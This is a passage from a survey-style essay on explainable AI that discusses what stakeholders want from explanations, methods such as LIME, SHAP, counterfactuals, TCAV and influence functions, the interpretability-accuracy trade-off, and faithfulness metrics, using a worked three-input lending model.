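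Someone who wants a lending system to be fair also wants to be able to tell whether it is. Langer and colleagues generalize this by distinguishing two facets of satisfying a desideratum. The substantial facet is satisfied if the system sufficiently has the properties the stakeholder wants, and the epistemic facet is satisfied if the stakeholder can tell whether, and to what extent, the system has them.

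Suppose an explanation shows the regulator that a foreign birthplace raises an applicant's risk score. The explanation gives her epistemic satisfaction because she can now tell that the system is unfair, even though this is bad news. The system is still as unfair as before, and the explanation helps change that only indirectly, by showing what needs fixing.

Autonomy is different because an explanation can directly increase it. The loan officer wants to make her own decisions, not just sign what the system recommends. An explanation can help her judge how much room the system leaves her, which is the epistemic facet, but understanding the recommendation also lets her weigh it for herself, which makes her more autonomous. Langer and colleagues conclude that the two facets are highly correlated here. This assumes that the bank allows her to depart from the recommendation. If she has to follow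 it, even a perfect understanding of the score doesn't make her more autonomous.

Usability falls in between. An explanation can show the officer whether the system suits her task, and knowing more about the system makes it somewhat easier to use, but large defects require a redesign. With trust, the facets can even diverge, because understanding a system better can lower trust in it.

Langer and colleagues think that explanations can always help people assess whether a system satisfies a desideratum (its epistemic facet), but can't always help the system satisfy it (its substantial facet). This makes the promise of explainable AI more modest and more believable. Their table is ambiguous on this point because it describes many of the desiderata with the phrase "assess and increase". An explanation may let a regulator assess a system's fairness, safety or legal compliance, but increasing any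 of them usually takes separate work. A study that finds better assessment therefore hasn't shown that the system improved.

### Transparency as a means and as an end

The table lists transparency as something that regulators want. *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* also counts it among the perspicuity properties, which would make it a means to what people want. Chazette and colleagues place it in between. In their model, explanations increase transparency and understandability, which then support the other qualities, such as user satisfaction, accountability and easier debugging.

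Transparency can be both a goal in itself and a means to another goal. A regulator may legally require a bank to provide transparency without saying why, and the bank must then comply regardless of the purpose. But the regulator probably wanted transparency in order to detect discrimination. Researchers can count greater transparency as a desideratum satisfied without checking whether it helps anyone detect discrimination, even when that was its purpose.

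### Conflicting and unjustified desiderata

Satisfying one desideratum can make another harder to satisfy. Langer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Langer and others that gave participants additional information about an automated personnel selection system. The information made the system seem more transparent but less acceptable. A regulator who wants transparency and a company that wants acceptance would draw opposite conclusions from this result. The company's own goals also conflict, since it wants to obey the regulator too.

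In the papers they reviewed, Chazette and colleagues found 57 qualities of a system that explainability might affect, and they marked each effect as positive, negative or both. They marked the effects on trade secrets and development costs as only negative. For privacy, they found support in the literature for both positive and negative effects. An explanation can help developers find and remove inputs that are correlated with sensitive information, but it may also have to disclose sensitive information. Explainability also reduces efficiency, because generating explanations takes computing power.

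A mark in the catalogue shows that someone has claimed or observed an effect, but not how large it is or how often it occurs. A bank could therefore use the catalogue as a checklist of possible side effects, but not to decide, for example, whether a gain in accountability is worth a loss of privacy.

People can also want things they should not get. Langer and colleagues suggest judging what people want by whether it is compatible with established moral theories and whether the law demands or forbids it. In their drastic example, the owner of a self-driving car wants it to put her survival first in any accident. In a milder one, a job applicant asks why she scored low on a selection test. A full answer might show later candidates how to score high without being more suitable for the job, and the employer would then have to discard the test.

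The applicant's request does not seem wrong in itself, however, and the employer could tell her which skills she was weak in while keeping the scoring rules confidential. How much harm an explanation does also depends on what the system measures. If a loan applicant learns that her debts counted against her and pays them off, she has raised her score in a way the bank should welcome. An explanation is more harmful when it reveals inputs that merely correlate with good repayment, because people can change those and remain just as risky.

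For such cases, Langer and colleagues recommend examining the desiderata of all the stakeholders for each system and context, with philosophers and lawyers helping to decide which trade-offs are acceptable. They don't give a formula for these decisions.

### Sorting the desiderata

A plain list also doesn't show researchers where to start. In *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) object that such lists present desiderata as independent and equally important, as if explainable AI had to satisfy them all at once. Hermanns also co-wrote the 2021 survey. The 2026 paper classifies more than 40 desiderata from the literature along three axes.

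The **target** axis identifies what has to meet the demand. This can be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved, or an institution. For example, fairness is a demand on the system, faithfulness on the method, satisfaction on people's state of mind, and accountability on institutions. Separating these targets helps prevent what Zhang and colleagues call misdirected optimisation, such as trying to fix a biased system by improving the screen that explains it. This is close to the distinction between epistemic and substantial satisfaction, but it also identifies what has to change.

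**Functional role** is the reason people want a quality. They may want it to gain knowledge, guide action, protect people from harm, shape people's understanding and experience, or support a moral or legal justification. Many qualities have several roles. Trust, for example, affects how people feel about a system and can also help legitimise its use.

**Mode of justification** is the grounds for a demand. Some demands, such as accuracy, rest on measurable properties or proofs. Others, such as keeping an explanation simple, are useful means to an end. A third group expresses ethical or social commitments, such as respect for autonomy. The fourth mode covers higher-order norms that determine which other requirements apply and how far. Zhang and colleagues call this mode meta-normative and include legal compliance and informed consent in it.

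Fairness shows how their axes work together. The target is the AI system, and the role is mainly protective because the aim is to prevent discrimination. They class the justification as meta-normative because the formal definitions of fairness conflict. Predictive parity requires favourable predictions to be equally reliable for every group, while equalised odds requires equal error rates across groups. If groups repay loans at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot meet both definitions, so choosing between them requires a further norm.

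### From desideratum to research task

Zhang and colleagues use this classification in a three-step procedure. Experts begin with a concrete situation and a few desiderata that matter most in it. They then draw a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one desideratum to another means that people have to satisfy the first before they can meaningfully pursue the second. Zhang and colleagues stress that the arrows stand for practical prerequisites, not strict logical or causal relations.

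Next, the experts assess how feasible each node is by asking whether the desideratum has a clear definition, whether someone has expressed it formally, whether existing computational methods can achieve it, and whether there are ways to measure success. A node that meets all four criteria is "operationalizable", meaning researchers can work on it now. A "mechanism-dependent" node first needs something new, such as an explanation method or an institutional process. "Downstream" nodes are the final goals, which researchers can't reach until the prerequisites are met. Finally, the experts turn the missing pieces into research tasks and decide which disciplines should take them on.

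Zhang and colleagues consider a person who oversees an AI system to prevent harm. Whoever deploys the system wants this overseer to reject malicious inputs and correct errors, with responsibility and performance as the final goals. For responsibility, they use an analysis by Sterz and colleagues (2024), in which an overseer needs sufficient knowledge of the situation, causal influence over the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. They turn these conditions into requirements for explanations, which must, for example, be understandable, fit the context and enable the overseer to act in time.

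They then ask what these demands presuppose. The overseer needs explanations that are readily available and quick to produce, that let her monitor the system's state, and that present causes in a consistent chronological order. Performance depends on the system's security and safety, which depend on the robustness of the AI system, which in turn depends on the robustness of the explanations.

They judge that researchers can already work on these nodes:

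| Desideratum | What it requires | Means available now |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation correctly describes what the system does | Tests that change the input and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies |
| Robustness of the explanation and of the AI system | Small changes or unfamiliar data do not upset them | Stress tests on data unlike the training data |
| Complexity | The explanation is as simple as it can be without losing essential information | Constraints that limit how many elements it uses |
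| Monitoring | People can keep observing how the system performs | Detection of anomalies and estimates of uncertainty |
| Actionability | The explanation tells people what they can change | Intervention protocols defined in advance |

The other nodes need more work. Chronology (the order of causes in time) and distinction (separating relevant from irrelevant factors) have mathematical formulations and measures, but explanation methods rarely implement them. Security and safety are well understood as properties of systems, but hardly anyone has studied what explanations can add to them. Effectiveness, fit with the context and understandability lack precise definitions, so it is unclear how to achieve or measure them.

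That last group includes the overseer's understanding of the explanation, on which everything else depends. By this assessment, researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful and simple, but have no settled way to test whether the overseer understands it. Chazette and colleagues were more optimistic about measuring understanding. The two views are compatible if questionnaires and usability tests measure understanding of one system in one task, but nobody yet knows how to define understanding across systems.

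A single explanation may not be able to satisfy several desiderata at once, even if each can be satisfied separately. Zhang and colleagues point out that most available techniques rely on attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. Methods that express the system's reasoning in human concepts suit actionability better. For example, an overseer can do more with "unstable income" than with sixty attribution scores. Reconciling the two kinds of method is one of six tasks they derive from the case. The others include building explanation methods that represent causes in time and having psychologists determine what makes an explanation effective in context.

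These tasks are more specific than "make AI accountable", but they are still large. One is to investigate how explanations can contribute to the security and safety of AI systems, which is a research programme and broader than the "benchmarkable and solvable units" that Zhang and colleagues set out to provide.

Some of the arrows are also open to dispute. An AI system can be robust without having any explanations, so it is hard to see why its robustness would require robust explanations. That arrow makes more sense as a claim about epistemic satisfaction, because an overseer who relies on explanations to judge a system's robustness will be misled if the explanations are unstable. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about their second case, a mandatory audit before a system goes on the market. The auditors depend on explanations for information about the system, so they need accessible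 and understandable explanations before they can judge its fairness or safety.

The direction of dependence is also unsettled. Zhang and colleagues write in their general instructions that demands on explanations usually presuppose demands on the system, but in the oversight case they treat the demands on explanations as the basis for the demands on the system.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both the classifications and the graphs rest on expert judgment. For instance, a computer scientist and a philosopher would read the sources, discuss their disagreements and settle on a classification, but other experts might choose a different one. Zhang and colleagues call each graph one of many possible analyses and say that the framework lacks large-scale empirical validation. They propose to test it by asking more experts to classify the desiderata and draw the dependencies. That would show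 how far experts agree, but not whether a dependency is correct. To check that, someone would have to look for real cases in which people achieved a goal without its supposed prerequisite.

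## What explanation methods produce

In Langer and colleagues' chain from method to purpose, the later steps depend on the information an explanation method produces. Some methods return a number for each input. Others return a changed loan application, a past borrower's record or a diagram of part of a neural network. A very small lending model makes the differences easy to see, because readers can check every answer by hand.

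### A lending model with three inputs

Suppose the bank scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 2:

score = 0.5 × income (in €10,000) − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.3 × years in current job

The applicant earns €40,000, has missed one payment and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.8, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant earns €50,000, has missed 0.5 payments, has been in the job for four years and scores 3.3.

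Anyone comfortable with arithmetic can understand this model without an explanation method, which makes it a good test case. The main families of methods answer different questions about such a model, or about the neural network that might replace it:

| Family | What the method needs | What it produces | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The model's outputs for many inputs | A number for each input | How much did each input contribute? |
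| Counterfactual | The model and a measure of distance | A changed input with another outcome | What would have had to be different? |
| Concept-based | Internal activations and examples of a concept | A measure of the concept's effect | Does the model respond to this concept? |
| Example-based | The training records | A few past cases | Which past cases lie behind this output? |
| Mechanistic | The network's weights and activations | A description of internal steps | How does the network compute its output? |
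| Written reasoning | A language model | A text | What argument accompanies the answer? |
| Inherently interpretable model | Training data | A model that people can read | How does the model treat any input? |

### Attributions

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one output by imitating the model in its neighbourhood. The program creates many variants of the input, runs them through the model and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and gives the variants closest to the original the most influence on the fit. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

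L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the original model, z is a variant of the input x, and πₓ(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from x. L therefore measures how badly g imitates f near x. Ω penalizes complexity, for example by limiting how many inputs g may use.

If an analyst varied the applicant's three inputs and fitted a weighted sum to the lending model's outputs, she would recover its weights of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, because the model is already a weighted sum. With a neural network, the fitted weights would describe only cases close to this applicant's.

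For texts and images, LIME creates variants by deleting words or greying out patches, so the explanation consists of words or patches that people can recognise. This limits what it can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. LIME's weighted sum may also fit badly if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. The analyst can measure the fit on the variants and report it with the explanation.

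SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The contribution of input i, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

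The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score given only the inputs in S. The factorial fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the expected score from learning input i, over all possible orders of learning the inputs.

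Three inputs have six orderings. In this model they all give the same result, because each input adds to the score independently of the others. If the inputs are also statistically independent, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average:

| Input | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 × (4 − 5) | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | −0.4 |
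| Years in job | 0.3 × (2 − 4) | −0.6 |

The contributions add up to −1.5, the gap between 3.3 and 1.8. Job tenure contributes most, even though it has the smallest weight in the formula, because the applicant is two years below the average.

The orderings matter when inputs interact. Suppose the bank subtracts a further 0.3 from the score of anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years in the job. Relative to the average applicant, the penalty appears only once both facts are known, so whichever fact comes second in an ordering is assigned all of it. Each fact comes second in half the orderings, so the Shapley values assign 0.15 of the penalty to each.

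Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a model's output among its inputs that has three properties at once: the contributions add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before. LIME with its usual settings can violate the first or the third. Lundberg and Lee also found a way to weight the input variants so that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values.

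The proof does not determine what to compare the applicant with. If the comparison is with someone who has the same income and job tenure but no missed payments, and who scores 2.6, the missed payment explains the whole gap. A model with sixty inputs also has more than a billion billion sets of inputs to consider, so software estimates the values from a sample, often assuming that the inputs are independent. That assumption is doubtful for lending, where people with long job tenure may tend to earn more.

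### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. They argued that, without explaining the model's internal logic, it can be enough to tell someone which change, such as a higher income, would have led to a different result.

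To find such a statement, a program keeps the trained model fixed and searches for a new input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model's output for x′ is close to the wanted output y′ (a score of 2 in the lending case). The second is small when x′ is close to the applicant's real data x. The program increases λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. With this measure, the program tends to change only a few inputs, which makes the result easier to communicate.

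The applicant is 0.2 points short. An income of €44,000 would have been enough, as would about two years and eight months in the job, or no missed payments. Which of these is closest depends on the distance measure. If incomes typically deviate by €15,000 and job tenures by two years, the change in income is a distance of 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27, and the change in tenure is a distance of 0.67/2, or about 0.33, so the income change is closer. If incomes typically deviate by €10,000, the income distance is 0.4 and the tenure change is closer.

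The closest change may not be the most useful one. The applicant may have no way to earn €4,000 more, but she can probably stay in her job for another eight months. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals, and one consideration they list for choosing them is how easily a person can make the change.

They also showed how a careless search goes wrong. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce a bias against black students. For one black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, they searched for changes that would lead to an average prediction. The search set race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, to −0.3. When they restricted race to 0 or 1 and used ordinary squared distances, the search changed the student's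 race to white and the grade average to 5.3, far outside the usual range. After they adjusted the distance for how much each input varies, the search produced a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

A search for a counterfactual can also change an image classifier's answer through tiny changes to a picture that people barely notice. Wachter and colleagues think this happens because the altered picture lies slightly outside the range of real images. A counterfactual must therefore be possible as well as close to the original. They considered the method not yet reliable for images.

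For the loan applicant, the attribution ranks job tenure as the largest factor, while the counterfactual is based on a change in income. Both are correct, because the attribution explains why she scored below the average applicant and the counterfactual gives one way to reach the threshold. She could not work out from the attribution how much longer she would need to stay in her job, or from the €44,000 figure alone that her short tenure lowered her score more than her income did.

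Neither answer shows whether the model treats groups fairly. If women at this bank have shorter job tenures on average, perhaps because more of them have taken time out to raise children, the model will lower their scores as a group. No attribution or counterfactual will name gender, because gender is not an input. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to find systematic bias. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, as it did for the law student, but race may still have mattered when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

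### Concepts and past cases

If the bank replaced its formula with a neural network that reads every transaction on an applicant's account, a loan officer would be in a similar position to Zhang and colleagues' overseer. A concept would help her more than a long list of attributions, because she would want to know whether the network responds to something like irregular pay.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method called TCAV for such questions. An analyst collects examples of the concept, here accounts with irregular pay, and a set of random accounts. She feeds both into the network and records the activations, the values that the units in one layer take. She then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction from the random accounts to the irregular ones represents the concept.

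The next step is to measure how the network's output responds when the activations move slightly in that direction. The sensitivity for an input x is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a stands for the activations for x, h computes the output from them, ∇h(a) shows how the output responds to small changes in each activation, and v is the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in a class for which S is positive. A score of 0.8 for refused applications would mean that in 80 per cent of them, a small step towards "irregular pay" makes refusal more likely. It would not show how much more likely.

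Kim and colleagues give the example of testing whether a classifier's recognition of zebras depends on stripes. They caution that even a random set of pictures produces a direction. To guard against meaningless results, they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random examples, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The method cannot reveal reliance on a concept that nobody tested, so the analyst must still think of the right one.

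A concept bottleneck model instead builds concepts into the network. In the version that *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines, one part of the model turns the input into concept scores between 0 and 1, and another part computes the output from those scores alone. A loan officer could see that an applicant scored 0.9 for irregular pay. The original models needed training data in which people had labelled every concept, but according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), later methods reduced this work, for instance by having a language model propose the concepts. One weakness is leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name does not suggest. The score for irregular pay might also encode where the applicant lives.

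Example-based explanations point to past cases. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one training record had been missing. The bank could find out by deleting a past borrower and training the model again. If this changed the weight on missed payments from −0.80 to −0.78, the applicant's score would rise from 1.80 to 1.82. Doing so for every borrower would take far too long, so Koh and Liang estimate the effect with a formula from statistics:

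influence of z on x = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a record. Read from right to left, the formula combines how strongly record z pulls on the parameters, how far they move when all the other records hold them back (H⁻¹), and how that movement changes the error on x. Deleting z, one of n records, changes the error on x by about −1/n times the formula's result.

Koh and Liang removed records from the training data of a simple handwritten-digit classifier and retrained it, and the estimates closely matched the results. Deep networks don't meet the method's mathematical assumptions, but Koh and Liang still found the estimates useful for them. Influential records also need not resemble the case being explained. *RelatIF* (2020) found that the same few training examples, often outliers, can rank as most influential for many different predictions. An applicant might then see the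 record of one unusual borrower who affected everybody's score. *RelatIF* corrects for this by limiting how much effect an example may have on the model as a whole.

Some models already make their predictions by comparing new cases with examples. ProtoGate, described in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), learns typical cases for each class and classifies a new case by its similarity to them. A bank could then show the applicant which typical defaulter she resembled, but it would still have to explain how the two were alike.

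### Mechanisms inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps by which a network computes its output. This is trivial for the three-input formula, because the steps are three multiplications and a sum. In a large network, even a single unit is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys methods for interpreting a model's internal activations. A common one is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection, each ideally with a single meaning. By mid-2024, researchers could extract such features from models with billions of parameters. They also look for circuits, which are groups of connected features that together perform a task. To test a circuit, they alter or switch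 off parts of it and check whether the output changes as expected.

In the bank's transaction network, researchers might find one feature for late rent, another for gaps in pay, and a connection that raises the risk estimate when both are active. A developer could use these findings to predict how the network will treat unusual accounts. But the features can vary with the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of the approach.

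Researchers can also train networks that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had roles that could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. These experiments used small models. The 2025 paper also describes a way to connect the approach to existing dense models, using "bridges" trained to translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one.

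### A language model's written reasoning

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence it, but an explanation the user requests afterwards cannot.

If the bank gave a language model the lending formula and the applicant's data, the model might write out 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.8 and recommend refusing the loan. The officer could check that sum. Without the formula, the model might write that two years in a job suggests instability, and the officer would have nothing to check that claim against. Even if the written reasoning is correct, the model may not have relied on it. Researchers investigate this by, for example, altering the reasoning and observing whether the answer changes.

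Barez and colleagues treat models' interpretations of themselves as a separate research direction that needs procedures for validating what the models report. Some of the methods they survey connect written explanations to a network's internals. In LatentQA, researchers train a language model to describe activations in words. The description draws on the network's internal state but can still be wrong.

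### Interpretable models and accuracy

The lending formula is an inherently interpretable model. A generalised additive model is more flexible because it replaces each weight with a curve. For example, the credit given for job tenure might rise steeply over the first two years and then level off. People can still read each curve separately. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), adding curves for pairs of inputs makes these models substantially more accurate while keeping them interpretable.

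Even these models may need some processing before they help anyone. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) point out that a program can extract short rules from a decision tree too large to read, or compare neighbouring branches to find a counterfactual. These explanations come from a separate procedure but are true to the tree because they use its actual structure.

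Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models necessarily predict less well. Poorer prediction is the usual objection to these models, and the DARPA programme assumed it. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of loan records whose columns all stand for something people understand. She prefers interpretable models partly because she thinks post hoc explanations can mislead.

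Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age and past crimes was equally accurate. She also cites studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, which suggests that the result is not just due to COMPAS being a poor black box. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

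Other comparisons support her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues evaluated modern generalised additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025), and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence against the trade-off in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). A study of 16 drug-research tasks, reviewed in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), partly supports her, since black boxes were more accurate but only by a limited amount.

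The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from tabular data. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of methods for such data, gave its best neural network a rating of 1,569 and its best linear model 919. The ratings work like those in chess. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so the network, which is 650 points ahead, should win about 42 comparisons for every one it loses. Ratings count wins regardless of margin, but the errors also differed considerably. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 31 per cent lower than the linear model's and only 6 per cent lower than the network's. Newer methods have since performed better. In the results for 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), the pretrained model Kumo-Tabular won about 95 per cent of its comparisons.

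Linear models are poor representatives of interpretable models, however, because they cannot represent curves or interactions unless someone builds them into the inputs. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, a linear method, scored 0.701 out of 1 on one dataset, close to the 0.716 of XGBoost, a black box made of many decision trees. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost 0.942, but a single decision tree reached 0.844 and the paper's own interpretable network 0.878. Most of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost on that dataset therefore came from choosing a linear model, though the other two interpretable models still scored below XGBoost.

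Rudin's claim also covers models that experts improve over several rounds with carefully prepared inputs, which a benchmark that runs every method on fixed data does not test. For tabular data, the evidence suggests that the loss in accuracy is often small but sometimes substantial, and that nobody can reliably predict its size. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They could predict fairly well which method would do best at estimating quantities, but not which would do best at yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a borrower will repay. Methods that enforced a very sparse structure also took much longer to train.

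In images and text, a single pixel or word fragment means little by itself, so a short formula over such inputs is unlikely to work well. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The weight-sparse language models do show a trade-off: for a model of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made it easier to interpret but less capable. However, a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both easier to interpret and more capable, so the trade-off depends partly on how much computing power developers are willing to use.

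*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying a generalised additive model and then more complex ones, and measuring the gain in performance at each step. A bank that did this with its loan records would know how many more defaults a neural network would predict than a simpler model, and could decide whether that improvement justified using a model its staff cannot understand.

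## Whether an explanation is true to the model

Nobody can check an explanation of a large neural network by redoing a sum, as they can with the lending formula, so a wrong explanation may look as convincing as a correct one. Researchers have developed many tests of whether explanations describe what a model does. These tests have exposed some poor explanation methods, but their results often conflict, partly because the same explanation can be true in one sense and misleading in another.

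### The qualities people ask for

*Components and Properties of Good Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models' Decisions*, a guide from the Slovak research institute KInIT, divides faithfulness, or fidelity, into soundness and completeness. A sound explanation contains nothing false about the model, and a complete one includes everything that mattered to the decision. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant only that her short time in the job counted against her. This explanation is sound but incomplete, because her income and her missed payment also lowered her score. It would be unsound if the bank also cited her age, which the formula does not use.

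Stability means nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations, and running a method twice on the same applicant gives the same result. LIME can fail the second requirement because it generates its variants at random. Simplicity means the explanation is short enough to take in. An explanation has contrast if it is specific to the outcome it explains, so a letter the bank could equally send to successful applicants has none. Speith cites Rudin's complaint that a heat map for an image's most probable class, such as "wolf", often looks much like the map for an unlikely one, such as "flute".

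Speith proposes three criteria for explanatory information: comprehensibility, fidelity and assessability. Information is assessable if it lets someone judge whether the system has the property they want. A clear and correct list of the factors behind one refusal, for example, does not let a regulator judge whether the bank treats women fairly.

Speith rated nine methods on these criteria, using published results and his own judgment. Only TCAV, which tests a network for a chosen concept, did well on all three. He considered LIME comprehensible and useful for assessment but gave it the lowest mark for fidelity. Counterfactuals also did badly on fidelity, because a change that would have altered the outcome need not be the reason for it. That is a strict standard, since an income of €44,000 would in fact have been enough under the lending formula.

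### What the metrics measure

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed the metrics that evaluate explanations without human participants. Their search, which ended in January 2025, found 362 publications that introduced such a metric or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups and recorded which of seven qualities each group measures.

Eighteen groups directly measure fidelity, more than measure any other quality. Twelve measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect. Only two measure consistency (whether repeated runs agree), two measure coverage (whether every output gets an explanation), and one measures efficiency. The other two qualities are parsimony, which is simplicity, and continuity, which is stability across similar cases. Having many metrics for a quality does not mean that researchers can measure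 it well. Fidelity has many partly because nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure it. Efficiency needs few because researchers can measure it mostly with a stopwatch.

Some popular tests of fidelity may measure plausibility instead. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a supposedly correct answer. In some of these tests, researchers build the answer into artificial data, but in others, people mark what they think the model should have used. If loan officers mark missed payments but the model relies on job tenure, a faithful explanation will get a low score. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that someone who sees an unexpected explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

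The metrics also suit some kinds of explanation better than others. Twenty-five groups apply to attributions. Only two have direct support in the literature for explanations in ordinary language, although Dembinsky and colleagues think 17 could work for them. None of the seven qualities corresponds to Speith's assessability, so an explanation could do well on all of them and still leave out what the regulator needs to know. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues advise comparing the results with those of random explanations, which at least shows whether a method does better than chance.

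### Deletion tests

One common way to test an attribution is to replace an input that it ranks highly and measure how much the output changes. In the lending formula, the applicant scored 1.8, and the attribution compared her with the average applicant. The bank can set each of her inputs to the average in turn:

| Input set to the average | New score | Rise in score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
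| Years in job | 2.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Income | 2.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 2.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The inputs that the attribution ranks higher change the score more, so the attribution passes. The match is exact because each input adds to the score independently.

Neural networks are harder to test. If a network receives both monthly salary and yearly income, deleting one may change its output little because the other carries the same information, so income would seem hardly to matter. Deletion can also create applicants unlike any in the training data, such as a 22-year-old with twenty years in her job, and the network's output for them may mean very little. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model without the deleted input. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that retraining can alter the model in uncontrolled ways, in which case the test no longer concerns the model that refused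 the loan.

### Choosing a reference

The bank did not have to use the average applicant. Suppose it instead compares the refused woman with an approved applicant who earns €52,000, has missed no payments and has also been in her job for two years. This person scores 3.2, and the attribution changes:

| Input | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
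| Income | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Missed payments | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Years in job | −0.6 | 0 |
| Total | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Missed payments now count most, and job tenure, which counted most before, doesn't count at all, even though the model, the applicant and the method are the same. Both attributions are faithful, because each correctly divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of the person the bank compares her with. A deletion test also confirms the new attribution if it uses the same reference. Giving her the approved applicant's payment record raises her score to 2.6, giving her the higher income raises it to 2.4, and her job tenure is already the same. But someone who tested the first attribution with the approved applicant's values would wrongly conclude that the effect it attributes to job tenure doesn't exist.

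"Missed payments counted most" is therefore incomplete unless the bank also says whom it compared her with. Lenders in the United States have to choose a comparison because they must tell refused applicants the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules gives two example methods, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). One compares the applicant with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with the average of all applicants. Two such comparisons can produce different main reasons, as the lending formula shows.

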